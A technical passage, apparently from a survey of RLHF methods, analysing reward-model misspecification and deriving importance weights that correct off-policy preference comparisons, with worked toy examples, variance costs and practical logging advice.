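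Limited capacity can also make a reward model contradict a consensus. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that are linear in fixed features. For some sets of responses and annotators, the fitted model ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons, and the frequent or heavily weighted ones can outweigh the unanimous one. It cannot happen if the model can give each response its own unconstrained score.

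Disagreement between annotators causes a different kind of misspecification. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, and B always beats C. Each annotator is consistent and the majority preferences contain no cycle, but no set of scores fits all three rates. Fitting scores to the old policy's comparisons puts A 0.2 above B, while fitting them to the new policy's comparisons puts B 1.3 above A, because the new policy mostly produces C, which always loses to B.

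More capacity does not help here, because the reward model's input does not identify who labelled each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and proves the Borda result for it, assuming uniformly sampled pairs. Hidden context includes the annotator's instructions. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on both parts receives only the prompt and the responses.

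Borda scores also depend on how many versions of an answer the policy writes. In the example with two groups of annotators, many paraphrases of C would help B as much as many exact copies. Halpern and colleagues present a loss that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores. The developer has to choose a similarity measure, and the loss corrects towards an even spread of responses rather than towards any policy's distribution.

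Preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three annotators, each with a complete ranking, whose average preferences form a cycle in which every response beats the next two-thirds of the time. If developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, disagreement without a cycle no longer affects the order. With the 60–40 split, A would then rank first under either policy, but the minority's preferences would be ignored. Majority voting does not remove a cycle, so repeated rounds of training can keep changing which response looks best.

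Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one annotators prefer, so it can represent a cycle. With unlimited capacity and data, it learns the same probabilities from any policy that covers the pairs. In practice, its accuracy would still depend on how many comparisons of each kind it was trained on.

### The inconsistency argument

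An estimator is consistent if it approaches its target as the data grow. Ackermann and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is an inconsistent estimator of the reward model after the first policy update. Its estimate approaches $\theta^\circ$, the best fit to pairs from the starting policy, rather than $\theta^*$, the best fit to pairs from the current policy.

In the cyclic example, the scores fitted to the old policy agree with annotators on 66 percent of its distinct pairs but only 43 percent of the new policy's. Their average loss on the new policy's pairs is 0.80, which is worse than guessing (0.69) and the best possible scores (0.66).

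The error carries over to the policy. The policy gradient raises the probability of responses whose learned score is above the policy's average, so if the scores are inconsistent, the gradient generally is too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the optimal policy even with unlimited labels and training. They propose reweighting the old comparisons to estimate $\theta^*$, which led to better policies in their experiments.

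Ackermann and colleagues' argument depends on their stated assumption that the human reward generally lies outside the reward-model class. If it lies inside the class, $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ give the same score differences and the inconsistency disappears. They acknowledge this when they describe their account as covariate shift under misspecification.

They also give an upper bound on the advantage of the reweighted fit. The bound is the sum of two terms, and they describe both as positive whenever the policies differ. The definitions guarantee only that the sum is not negative. One term can be negative if the new policy's pairs are easier to predict, and the sum is zero in the well-specified limit. Even if both terms were positive, an upper bound could not prove that the reweighted fit has an advantage.

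Ackermann and colleagues show that the policy trained on $\theta^\circ$ earns no more reward than the policy trained on $\theta^*$, but they measure that reward with $\theta^*$ itself. When annotators disagree or their preferences form a cycle, $\theta^*$ is also a compromise. In the cyclic example, annotators prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, but scores fitted to the new policy would favour B 66 percent of the time, even with perfect reweighting.

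### The case for unweighted maximum likelihood

If the reward model is well-specified, weighting has no bias to remove. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result: ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data, which here means minimising the unweighted logistic loss, is the best available method. With $n$ observations, and apart from constant and logarithmic factors, its excess loss on the target distribution is

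$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the average Fisher information matrices of one observation under the source and target distributions. The inverse $\mathcal I_S^{-1}$ gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and $\mathcal I_T$ gives the cost of errors in them on the target. Ge and colleagues prove a matching lower bound that applies to every method, including weighted ones. Their result doesn't require the density ratio to be bounded, whereas their guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood does.

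For true scores of 0, 1 and 2, with the old policy as source and the new one as target, the trace is 3.9. The corresponding quantity for the weighted fit is 6.2, so weighting raises the expected excess loss by about 60 percent. Fresh comparisons from the new policy would give a value of 2. Unweighted maximum likelihood is the best use of the old comparisons in this case, but it needs about twice as many of them as new ones to reach the same expected excess loss.

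Ge and colleagues also prove that the ranking of the methods can reverse when the model is misspecified. In some misspecified problems, weighted maximum likelihood converges to the right parameters while unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong ones, and in at least one of these problems the weighted method is optimal. The cyclic example is also one where weighting helps. As the dataset grows, the weighted fit's excess loss on the new policy's distinct pairs falls towards zero, while the unweighted fit's remains at 0.14 per comparison.

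### Which case do real reward models resemble?

Ge and colleagues expect modern models to be close to well-specified, because models with so many parameters can represent almost any relation between input and label. Their theorems require the loss to have a unique minimum and the data to identify the parameters, so they apply only loosely to large neural networks, which normally meet neither condition.

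Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied a family of regression methods ranging from simple linear models to highly flexible ones. They agree that added capacity moves a model towards the well-specified case and makes it more robust to covariate shift. But they prove that even flexible models converge to a projection that depends on the training distribution when the true function lies outside the class, for example when the function jumps and the class contains only smooth functions.

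*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) offers evidence that a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes. The experiments used questions with known answers and compared the reward's predicted probabilities with the correctness of 25,600 responses sampled during each training run. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another reward built on the same underlying model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat over training. Neither reward was calibrated on the policy's answers. The policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters. The questions also had an answer key, which removes disagreement about which response is right, so the result is weak evidence about rewards for style or tact.

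RLHF is mostly used for qualities of that less definite kind, and for these a larger network removes only one cause of misspecification. It can replace a crude rule about length with a better one, but it cannot infer from the text alone which annotator will judge a response, or rank responses consistently with cyclic preferences. Most reward models trained on many people's labels are therefore probably misspecified to some degree. The size of the resulting bias is much less certain. If annotators mostly agree, or if their disagreements are similar across both policies' responses, the best-fitting reward model may hardly change with the sampling policy.

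Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences exactly if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent. When someone produces the winner by editing the loser, the two responses are far from independent, which Pukdee and colleagues regard as a sign that the model may be misspecified. This does not prove misspecification, since the model can hold without independence. Independence is also difficult to test between long texts.

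### What overoptimization can show

In 2022, Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimisation to distribution shift. In their example, longer answers are always better among the training responses, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then pushes the policy to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better. They had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been better, and they expected such failures to account for most of the decline in the gold score.

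Training also amplifies such errors, because the exponential weighting in the KL-penalised optimum makes responses with too high a score more probable. Averaging the errors over the reference policy's responses therefore understates the harm. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this exponential weighting to importance weighting.

A falling gold score does not show whether the reward model is misspecified, because even a well-specified model makes large errors on responses that were rare in a finite dataset, and optimisation exploits those errors. Gao and colleagues used a single gold model as the judge, which rules out disagreement between judges and preference cycles as causes of misspecification, but not limited capacity in the reward model.

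Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons each raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. The benefit of size is what we would expect if capacity were limiting the smaller models, but larger models may also learn more from the same labels. The benefit of more comparisons suggests ordinary estimation error, at least over the range they tested. Reward models with the same validation loss tended to withstand optimization about equally well, whether they reached it with more parameters or more data, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak.

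A more direct test would train two identical reward models, one on pairs from the starting policy and one on pairs from the later policy, and compare them on the later policy's responses as both datasets grow. If the difference vanishes, estimation error caused it. If it levels off above zero, the reward model is misspecified in a way that matters for the later policy. A gold reward model can supply enough labels for this test. To include disagreement, the test would need several gold models with different rankings, and the learned reward model's inputs must not identify which gold model supplied each label.

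## Which density ratio corrects the comparisons for a different policy?

If the reward model is misspecified, its scores depend on how often each pair occurs in the data. Old comparisons can then replace new ones only if a pair weight makes each pair count in proportion to how often the new policy would produce it. This weight has a simple form when developers draw both responses independently from one known policy, and other forms when they collect the pairs differently.

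### Deriving the pair weight

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy and $\pi$ the target policy. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. To produce it, a developer picks the prompt with probability $P(x)$ and draws two responses, and an annotator prefers $y_w$. The winner may be the first or the second draw, which gives a factor of 2:

$$P_\mu(x,y_w,y_l)=2\,P(x)\,\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

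If the target policy had written the responses, the probability of the same record would be

$$P_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)=2\,P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the 2, the prompt probability and the labelling probability, which leaves the product of the two response ratios:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)}.$$

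Ackermann and colleagues multiply each old comparison's loss by this weight when they retrain the reward model.

In the toy case, the response ratios of A, B and C are 1/6, 1 and 6.

| Pair | Frequency under old policy | Pair weight | Weighted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.36 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | 0.06 |
| A and C | 0.12 | 1/6 × 6 = 1 | 0.12 |
| B and C | 0.06 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.36 |

After weighting, each pair has exactly the frequency it would have under the new policy. The pair of A and C keeps a weight of 1 because A is six times rarer under the new policy and C is six times more common, so their ratios multiply to 1.

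The derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so it also holds for preferences that no scores can reproduce. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, fitting the old comparisons without weights gives the ranking C, A, B. Adding pair weights changes the ranking to B, C, A, which matches the one from the new policy's own comparisons.

Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged, but multiplying by a factor that varies between prompts changes them. The correction therefore depends on how the developer handles pairs of identical responses. A developer who discards these pairs can use the weights unchanged. A developer who redraws until the responses differ collects extra pairs on prompts where the policy often repeats itself, and has to multiply each weight by the probability that two draws from $\mu$ differ on that prompt.

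### What the cancellation requires

The prompt probability cancels only if the old and new comparisons use the same distribution of prompts. Otherwise, the weight must also be multiplied by the prompt's new probability divided by its old probability. If coding questions rise from 20 to 40 percent of the prompts, this factor is 2 for each old comparison on a coding question and 0.75 for each of the others, provided the mix of prompts within each group stays the same.

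In a chat, the prompt includes the model's earlier turns, which also depend on the policy. If the old policy wrote them, the exact weight includes a ratio for each of those turns. The probabilities of the users' replies cancel as long as users respond to the same text in the same way under both policies. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) derives this cancellation for any sequence in which a policy and its environment take turns. Verl is a software library for reinforcement learning on language models.

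Labelling behaviour has to stay the same too. Otherwise, the ratio keeps the factor $P_{\text{new}}(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)/P_{\text{old}}(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$. Computing that factor would require the new preference probabilities, which the reward model is supposed to learn.

The sampling policy must also be able to produce every response that the target policy can produce. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this condition full support:

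$$\pi(y\mid x)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \mu(y\mid x)>0.$$

Systems such as recommenders log an action, its reward and the probability of choosing that action. If the logging policy never takes some actions, a weighted estimate of another policy's reward is wrong by the amount the other policy would earn from those actions, and more data cannot remove the error.

The effect on comparisons is larger because the sampling policy must be able to produce both responses in a pair. If the target policy gives a share $s$ of its probability to responses that the sampling policy cannot produce, the old data can represent only $(1-s)^2$ of the target's pairs. Suppose the sampling policy can write A and B but never C, and the target policy writes C 60 percent of the time. The weighted loss then omits the 84 percent of the target's pairs that contain C.

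Sachdeva and colleagues examine one remedy, restricting the new policy to responses that the sampling policy can produce. The restricted policy would produce A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. The weights would then be valid only for this restricted policy, which cannot produce C.

### Pairs from several models or many candidates

Developers often form pairs in some other way than by two independent draws from one policy. The general rule is to divide the target's frequency for an unordered pair by the frequency with which the collection method produces it:

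$$w(x,\{y,y'\})=\frac{2\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{P_{\text{collected}}(\{y,y'\}\mid x)}\qquad (y\neq y').$$

The table gives the toy weights for four collection methods, with the new policy as the target.

| Collection method | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the old policy | 0.17 | 1 | 6 |
| One draw from each policy | 0.29 | 0.32 | 1.71 |
| Half the pairs from the old policy, half from the new | 0.29 | 1 | 1.71 |
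| Best and worst of three draws from the old policy | 0.12 | 0.51 | 10 |

When the two responses come from different models $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, either model could have written either response, so the denominator is $\mu_1(y\mid x)\mu_2(y'\mid x)+\mu_1(y'\mid x)\mu_2(y\mid x)$. The display order should be random, because if annotators tend to favour the response on the left and one model always appears there, the label depends on which model wrote which response, and the labelling probability no longer cancels.

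For data pooled from several checkpoints, let $\alpha_k$ be the share of pairs in which checkpoint $\mu_k$ wrote both responses. The weight is

$$w(x,\{y,y'\})=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mu_k(y\mid x)\,\mu_k(y'\mid x)}.$$

Both responses in a pair come from the same checkpoint, so averaging the checkpoints into one policy and using its probabilities gives the wrong weights. In the toy case, the averaged policy has probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, and would give the pair of A and C a weight of 0.49 instead of 1. If the dataset records which checkpoint wrote each pair, a developer can also divide by that checkpoint's probabilities alone, but then every checkpoint must have full support. The pooled denominator only requires that, for each pair, at least one checkpoint can write both responses.

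Selecting a pair from $n$ candidates changes its frequency again. If annotators rank all the candidates and the developer keeps every pair, as for InstructGPT, each pair is still two independent draws and the product of response ratios applies. If a rule selects one pair for annotation, the denominator becomes

$$2\,\mu(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)\binom n2 S(y,y'),$$

where $S(y,y')$ is the average chance that the rule selects these two when $\mu$ supplies the other $n-2$ candidates. Random selection makes the last two factors cancel. Choosing the best and worst candidates by some existing score gives $S=g^{\,n-2}$ when there are no ties, where $g$ is the share of the policy's responses that score between the two. With six candidates, a pair at the 10th and 90th percentiles occurs about 6 times as often as under random selection, and its weight has to be divided by 6. A pair only 20 percentiles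 apart occurs about 42 times less often. For more complicated rules, a developer can estimate $S$ by simulation, without any new labels.

In the last row of the table, the score ranks C above B and B above A. Ignoring the selection step and using the weights 1/6, 1 and 6 would give the pair of B and C 41 percent of the total weight on distinct pairs, whereas the new policy's data would give it 67 percent.

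Some datasets combine several of these complications. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sampled five responses per prompt from its own model and added one from GPT-4-turbo, which also scored the responses. It took a response that scored 5 or 6 as the winner and a random response at least one point lower as the loser, and dropped prompts without such a pair. An exact weight for these data would need GPT-4-turbo's probability of writing each response, the chance that the scores lead to that pair, and a correction for the dropped prompts.

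### Dropping ties and weak preferences

Developers sometimes discard comparisons in which the annotator had only a slight preference. Whether a comparison is kept then depends on its label, and the pair weight cannot correct for this.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, half of them strongly, and the other 40 percent prefer $y'$, a quarter of them strongly. Strong preferences for $y$ then make up 30 percent of the labels, and strong preferences for $y'$ make up 10 percent. If the developer drops the weak preferences, $y$ wins 75 percent of the remaining comparisons instead of 60 percent. The pair weight doesn't change this figure, because it is the same whichever response wins.

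In the derivation, the probability of keeping the label appears in the denominator but not in the numerator. Correcting for it would require a weight of 2 when $y$ wins and 4 when $y'$ wins. A developer can estimate these weights only from records of the discarded labels. If fresh comparisons would go through the same filter, the probability of keeping the label cancels, and the reweighted data match the filtered fresh data. Both would exaggerate the annotators' preferences in the same way.

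Ties are easier to handle if the annotators who call them would otherwise have split between the two responses in the same proportion as the rest. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* gives Bianca Zadrozny's 2004 theorem that weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of being kept removes the selection bias, if that chance depends on the example's input but not on its label. Suppose half the annotators call a pair a tie, 30 percent prefer $y$ and 20 percent prefer $y'$. Under the assumption about ties, the true preference for $y$ is 60 percent, and a weight of 2 makes up for the comparisons lost to ties. If a tie instead counts as half a win for each response, the preference is 55 percent, which can't be calculated without the tie records.

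A filter that depends only on the text, such as the limits that Nie and colleagues set on differences in length and emojis, restricts the support of the data. The weights remain valid for the remaining pairs, but no weighting can recover pairs that the filter always removes. The data can therefore represent only those of a target policy's pairs that would pass the same filter.

### From a concentrated policy to a broader target

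Weights can also adjust comparisons from a trained policy to match a broader one, for example when a developer wants to reuse recent comparisons in a reward model for several language models. If the data come from the new toy policy and the old one is the target, every weight becomes its reciprocal, so the pair A and B gets a weight of 6 and the pair B and C gets 1/6. If the target gives A, B and C equal probability, the weights are 3.7 for A and B, 1.9 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C.

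The more concentrated the sampling policy, the more the result depends on a few records. With probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, only about 3 of 1,000 comparisons pair A with B. Each of them needs a weight of 69 to represent the equal-probability target, and together they carry a third of the total weight on distinct pairs. The expected loss is still correct, but the estimate is much less precise.

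If training reaches the KL-penalised optimum, the learned scores determine the weights. The response ratio from the reference policy to the optimum is $\exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, so the pair weight is

$$w=\frac{1}{Z(x)^2}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)+r_\theta(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The label depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, but the weight depends on their sum. Reweighting comparisons from the reference policy to the trained policy therefore gives more weight to pairs in which both responses score highly, and reweighting in the other direction gives more weight to pairs in which both score poorly. Computing the weights from the policies' probabilities is safer than computing them from the scores, because real training only approximates the optimum.

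### The weight in Weighted Preference Optimization

Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose roughly 63,000 comparisons contain responses from many other models. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), multiplies DPO's loss on each comparison by

$$w_{\text{WPO}}=\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy currently in training. The sampling policy's probabilities do not appear. The gradient treats the weight as a constant, so training does not try to change it.

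WPO justifies its weight with a thought experiment. If we drew pairs from the current policy and kept only those already labelled in the dataset, each labelled pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\pi(y_l\mid x)$. This weighting is correct if the dataset lists every possible pair once. But a sampled dataset contains more records of the responses its sampling policy was more likely to produce, and the WPO weight doesn't correct that imbalance. Removing duplicates doesn't help with real text, because the extra records are many different responses of the same kind.

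Ackermann and colleagues show that the weight is an exact correction only if the sampling policy was uniform, giving every response the same probability. In the toy case, the weights are 0.03 for A and B, 0.06 for A and C, and 0.18 for B and C. These are their effects on the share of each distinct pair:

| Source of the comparisons | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, unweighted | 67% | 22% | 11% |
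| Old policy, WPO weights | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Uniform policy, WPO weights | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| New policy, unweighted | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| New policy, WPO weights | 2% | 10% | 88% |

The WPO weight only partly corrects the old comparisons, and it also reweights comparisons that are already on-policy, which need no correction.

Zhou and colleagues use a modified weight in practice, since the probability of a long response is tiny and varies greatly between pairs. They replace it with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They also want the current policy's own responses to receive weights near 1, however confident the policy is on a given prompt. By default, they therefore divide each token's probability $p_t$ by $s_t$, the average probability of a token sampled at that position. A response of $n$ tokens then has the weight

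$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t}{s_t}\right)^{1/n},\qquad s_t=\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2.$$

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divisor is 0.38 and their factors are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. This version measures how typical a response is of the current policy. It is not a density ratio, and only the unmodified weight is exact under uniform sampling. Ackermann and colleagues consider WPO a reasonable choice when the sampling policy is unavailable, although it beat DPO in only three of the six settings in their main experiments.

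### What to record at collection time

An exact weight requires the probability with which the system actually sampled each response. This is the product of the token probabilities, including the one for the token that ends the response. For 300 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is about $10^{-90}$, so software works with logarithms:

$$\log w=\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\ \sum_t\big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

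Small differences accumulate in this sum. Li notes that if the new policy makes each token 1.1 times as likely, a response of 10 tokens has a ratio of 2.6 and a response of 100 tokens has a ratio of about 13,780. Errors in the recorded log-probabilities accumulate in the same way. If they are too low by 0.01 per token, the weight of a pair of 300-token responses is too high by a factor of about 400.

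Developers therefore need to save the exact checkpoint that generated each response. Li points out that when generation and training run in parallel, some responses come from a checkpoint that is already out of date. With the saved checkpoint and settings, a developer can pass the old text through the model again and recompute its probabilities, apart from small differences caused by software. If the provider of a hosted model has since withdrawn it, the developer has only what was recorded at the time.

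The sampling temperature $T$ also changes the probabilities, by raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the toy responses were single tokens, sampling the old policy at a temperature of 0.7 would change its probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The correct weight for B and C would then be 13, but a developer who forgot the temperature would use 6. Ackermann and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling their training pairs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The target policy's temperature also affects the weight, because it changes that policy's probabilities in the same way.

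Even a log-probability that the software returned with the response can be the wrong one. By default, vLLM, a program for running language models, computes log-probabilities before applying the temperature, repetition penalties or any truncation, according to its documentation. The `processed_logprobs` setting returns the values after these steps. An older version returned values computed after the penalties and temperature, so the record should also include the software version.

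A quick check is to average the response ratios over the old policy's samples. With full support and correct probabilities, the expected value is 1. In the toy case with the forgotten temperature, it is 0.69. For long responses, the average in a finite sample often falls below 1 even when both conditions hold, because much of the expected value comes from a few rare responses that may be missing from the sample.

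### Truncation removes support

Many systems sample from a truncated distribution over tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains that both methods eliminate the other tokens and rescale the probabilities of those that remain. With single-token responses and top-p sampling at $p = 0.85$, the old toy policy would produce A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3, and never C.

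Ackermann and colleagues treat the support condition as met because language models give every response a positive probability, but a truncated sampler does not. Suppose that at each step the target policy puts 2 percent of its probability on tokens that the old sampler had excluded. Only about 0.2 percent of the target policy's 300-token responses would contain none of these tokens. If we drew pairs of such responses from the target policy, the old sampler could have produced both responses in only about 5 of every million pairs.

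*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem across several sciences and emphasises that a single impossible step invalidates the ratio for a whole sequence. Such a gap rules out an exact correction to the whole target policy, but not to the part of it that the sampler could produce. In the toy case, A and B still have valid ratios after truncation has removed C. The paper's claim that such a gap makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no outcomes in common, is therefore too strong.

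### Disagreement between inference and training software

Laboratories usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model weights are identical. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch, which arises because the programs round numbers differently and do their calculations in a different order. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks they use.

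Let $p$ be the training program's probability for a token, $q$ the inference program's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds. Yu and colleagues show that

$$\frac pq-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

A difference of $\varepsilon=0.5$ changes the ratio by less than 1 percent when $p=0.99$, but by 52 percent when $p=0.2$. The measured differences were typically close to zero, but were occasionally very large in the mixture-of-experts models.

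In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the training program's probabilities belong in the numerator of the density ratio. The denominator should use the inference program's probabilities, recorded when it sampled the response, and the same is true for a pair weight. But if the reward model will later score responses from the same inference program, the pair weight's numerator should come from that program too.

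### Estimating the ratio when the sampler is unknown

A developer who doesn't know the sampling policy can estimate the ratio by training a classifier. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes classification by logistic regression as the most common way to estimate a density ratio from two sets of samples. The developer generates responses from the target policy and trains the classifier to distinguish them from the old ones. The new responses need no preference labels.

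If the classifier gives a response a probability $c$ of coming from the target policy, and there are $n_{\text{old}}$ old and $n_{\text{new}}$ new responses, then

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\approx\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

In the toy case with equal numbers of samples from each policy, 6 of every 7 copies of C come from the new policy, so $c=0.857$ and the estimated ratio is 6. The classifier can also take whole pairs as input and estimate the pair weight directly, including the effects of several source models or an unknown selection rule. The input must exclude which response won, and any difference in prompts between the two sets will affect the estimate.

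The estimates are least reliable where the weights are largest. If the classifier gives C a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.857, the ratio rises from 6 to 9. Long responses from two language models are often easy to tell apart, so the classifier's outputs move towards 0 or 1 and the ratios towards zero or infinity. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* reports that the estimates become significantly less accurate when the distributions are far apart, and describes a method that estimates the ratio through a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplies the results. Saved checkpoints from the training run could supply these datasets, although the errors of the separate estimates would also multiply.

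## How much precision does the reweighting cost, and can the cost be reduced?

Pair weights make old comparisons represent the new policy on average, but the result depends on fewer records. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from the old toy policy, about 540 contain two different responses. Only about 60 of these compare B with C, but each has a weight of 6, so together they make up two thirds of the total weight.

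### Effective sample size

Suppose we average some quantity over $n$ comparisons with weights $w_i$, and its values vary independently with variance $s^2$. The weighted average has variance $s^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while an ordinary average of $m$ values has variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons with about the same precision:

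$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]}\quad\text{if the weights average 1}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single comparison has all the weight. In the toy case, the mean squared weight of the 540 distinct pairs is 4.24, so their effective sample size is about 127, or 24 percent of their number. The calculation should exclude pairs of identical responses because they carry no information. A pair made of two copies of C would have a weight of 36, and including such pairs would lower the figure to 6.5 percent.

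The formula doesn't account for differences in how informative the comparisons are. With true scores of 0, 1 and 2, the weighted fit's expected excess loss is about 3.1 times that of a fit to the same number of fresh comparisons. By that measure, 100 old comparisons are as useful as about 32 fresh ones.

### Tokens multiply, and so do responses

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the response ratio is also a product:

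$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A comparison contains two independently drawn responses, so its weight is the product of the token ratios in both. Chen and colleagues note that if the token ratios were independent and identically distributed, the mean squared ratio of a sequence would be the mean squared ratio of one token raised to the power of the length. Suppose the mean squared token ratio is 1.01, which reduces the effective sample size by about 1 percent for a single token. Two responses of 300 tokens each then have a mean squared pair weight of $1.01^{600}\approx 390$, and 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 260.

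*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the same accumulation in reinforcement learning, where the ratios for long records of an agent's actions can span several orders of magnitude and a few samples can dominate the average.

### How far can the policy move?

A simple model relates the loss of precision to the KL divergence. Let $\ell=\log(\pi/\mu)$ be the log-ratio of a response drawn from the sampling policy, and suppose it is normally distributed with variance $s^2$. The response ratio must average 1, which fixes the mean of $\ell$ at $-s^2/2$. Among responses drawn from the target policy, the mean of $\ell$ is $+s^2/2$. This second mean is the divergence $K$ of the target from the sampling policy, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Hence $s^2=2K$, and

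$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[e^{2\ell}\big]=e^{2K},\qquad \mathbb E_\mu[w^2]=\big(e^{2K}\big)^2=e^{4K}.$$

The last step squares the result because a pair has two responses. The table also gives an upper limit that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The mean squared response ratio is always at least $e^{K}$, so the mean squared pair weight is at least $e^{2K}$.

| Divergence in nats | Mean squared pair weight, normal model | Worth of 100,000 comparisons, normal model | Upper limit for any distribution |
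|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 67,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 | 55 | 1,800 | 13,500 |
| 10 | $2\times10^{17}$ | effectively none | effectively none |

These figures come from an illustrative model, not from measurements of real policies. The mean squared weight depends on the extreme tail of the log-ratios, where a normal approximation is least reliable. For example, best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.8 nats, and its exact response ratio never exceeds 16. If no two responses tie, 100,000 comparisons from the original policy give about as much precision as 1,500 from the best-of-16 policy, while the normal model predicts 65. Real policies may therefore lose less precision than the middle columns show, but at 10 nats the exact correction fails whatever the distribution of the log-ratios.

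The effective sample size computed from a dataset can hide this failure. It can never be less than 1, however little information the data contain about the target policy. In the normal model at 10 nats, pairs from the target policy typically have a log-weight near 20. The old pairs have an average log-weight of −20, and the largest among 100,000 is typically about 8. The comparisons that should determine the result are missing from the dataset, so the effective sample size is calculated from only the less extreme weights that did appear.

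### The bound on the weighted reward model's error

Ackermann and colleagues prove a guarantee for the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no comparison's loss exceeds $C_l$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta)-L_\pi(\theta^*)\le W\left[\,4\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)+C_l\left(\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/2}\right].$$

The left side is the excess loss on the new policy's pairs, compared with the best reward model in the class. $N$ is the number of old comparisons. The first term in the brackets contains the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)$ of the score differences, which is larger for more flexible reward models. The second term accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, and it grows if we choose a smaller $\delta$ to get more confidence.

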